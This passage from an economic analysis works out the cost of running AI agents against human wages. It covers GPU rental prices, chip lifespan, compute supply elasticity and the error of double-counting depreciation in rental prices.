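Once chips are busy at all hours, running more agents takes more chips. Esposito and Zhang assume that the supply of computing rises with its price at a fixed elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, doubling the amount of computing in use doubles its price, and if it is 2, the price rises by 41%. If continuous running cuts costs 4.38-fold, but firms respond by running so many more agents that the price of computing doubles, the net saving is only 2.19-fold. If costs fall tenfold a year, that saving brings break-even forward by four months instead of eight.

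GPU rents rose in 2026 as firms ran more agents. SemiAnalysis recorded a 38% rise in one-year H100 contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026. If costs otherwise fall tenfold a year, a rise of that size delays the date by about seven weeks. Jeong reported a 22% rise in one month that summer. A tenfold yearly fall is about 1.21-fold a month, so that rise cancelled a month of progress for a customer renting at those prices.

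Chip life and rents also tend to offset each other, for the reasons given in the section on chip life. A forecaster who assumes both a three-year life and doubled rents multiplies 1.75 by 2 and gets 3.5, but the two assumptions don't fit together, because chip lives that short usually come with a glut and rents that high with a shortage.

Heavy use might also wear chips out sooner. Suppose a chip lasts six years at 2,000 hours a year but only three if it runs continuously. Continuous running would then cut the capital cost per hour by a factor of 2.5 instead of 4.38, which is still a large saving. Records of older chips give little reason to expect that much wear. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records to estimate that large systems need 5% to 20% more chips to cover failures. This doesn't show that heavy use shortens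 a chip's life, but buying 20% more chips would delay break-even by about a month if costs fall tenfold a year.

The number of work hours that share the development cost also depends on running hours. At 3.6 chip-hours per human-equivalent hour, doing a billion hours of work in a year takes about 411,000 chips running all the time, or 1.8 million running 2,000 hours each. If the developer has only 411,000 chips and runs each for 2,000 hours, the model does 228 million hours of work. A $1 billion development cost then adds $4.38 to the cost of each hour of work instead of $1. A forecast that combines short running hours with a billion hours of work therefore has to include enough chips to do that work.

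### Counting the same cost twice

A rental price already includes what the owner expects to lose from idle time and from the chip's falling value, so a forecaster who adds those losses to it counts them twice. For example, the October H100 price of $2.74 an hour in EconoTimes comes to $9.86 per human-equivalent hour at 3.6 chip-hours. Multiplying that by 4.38 because the AI works only office hours, and by 1.75 because chips last three years instead of six, gives about $76, well above a wage of $50. Break-even then appears to be two months away if costs fall tenfold a year, and 19 months away if they fall 1.3-fold a year.

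If a firm can rent computing by the hour at that price and stop paying when the work is done, the correct figure is $9.86, and the computing already costs less than the worker.

A firm that rents the chip for a whole year also pays for the hours when the chip is idle. If it uses the chip for only 2,000 hours at the same $2.74, computing costs $43 per human-equivalent hour. That is below the $50 wage, but adding review at 24% brings the total above it. The factor for chip life does not apply, because the firm does not own the chip.

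Only an owner who starts from the purchase price should include both running hours and cost spreading, and a buyer of tokens should include neither. For an owner, the $50,000 example chip, used 2,000 hours a year for three years, costs $10.92 an hour with upkeep and power, or about $39 per human-equivalent hour.
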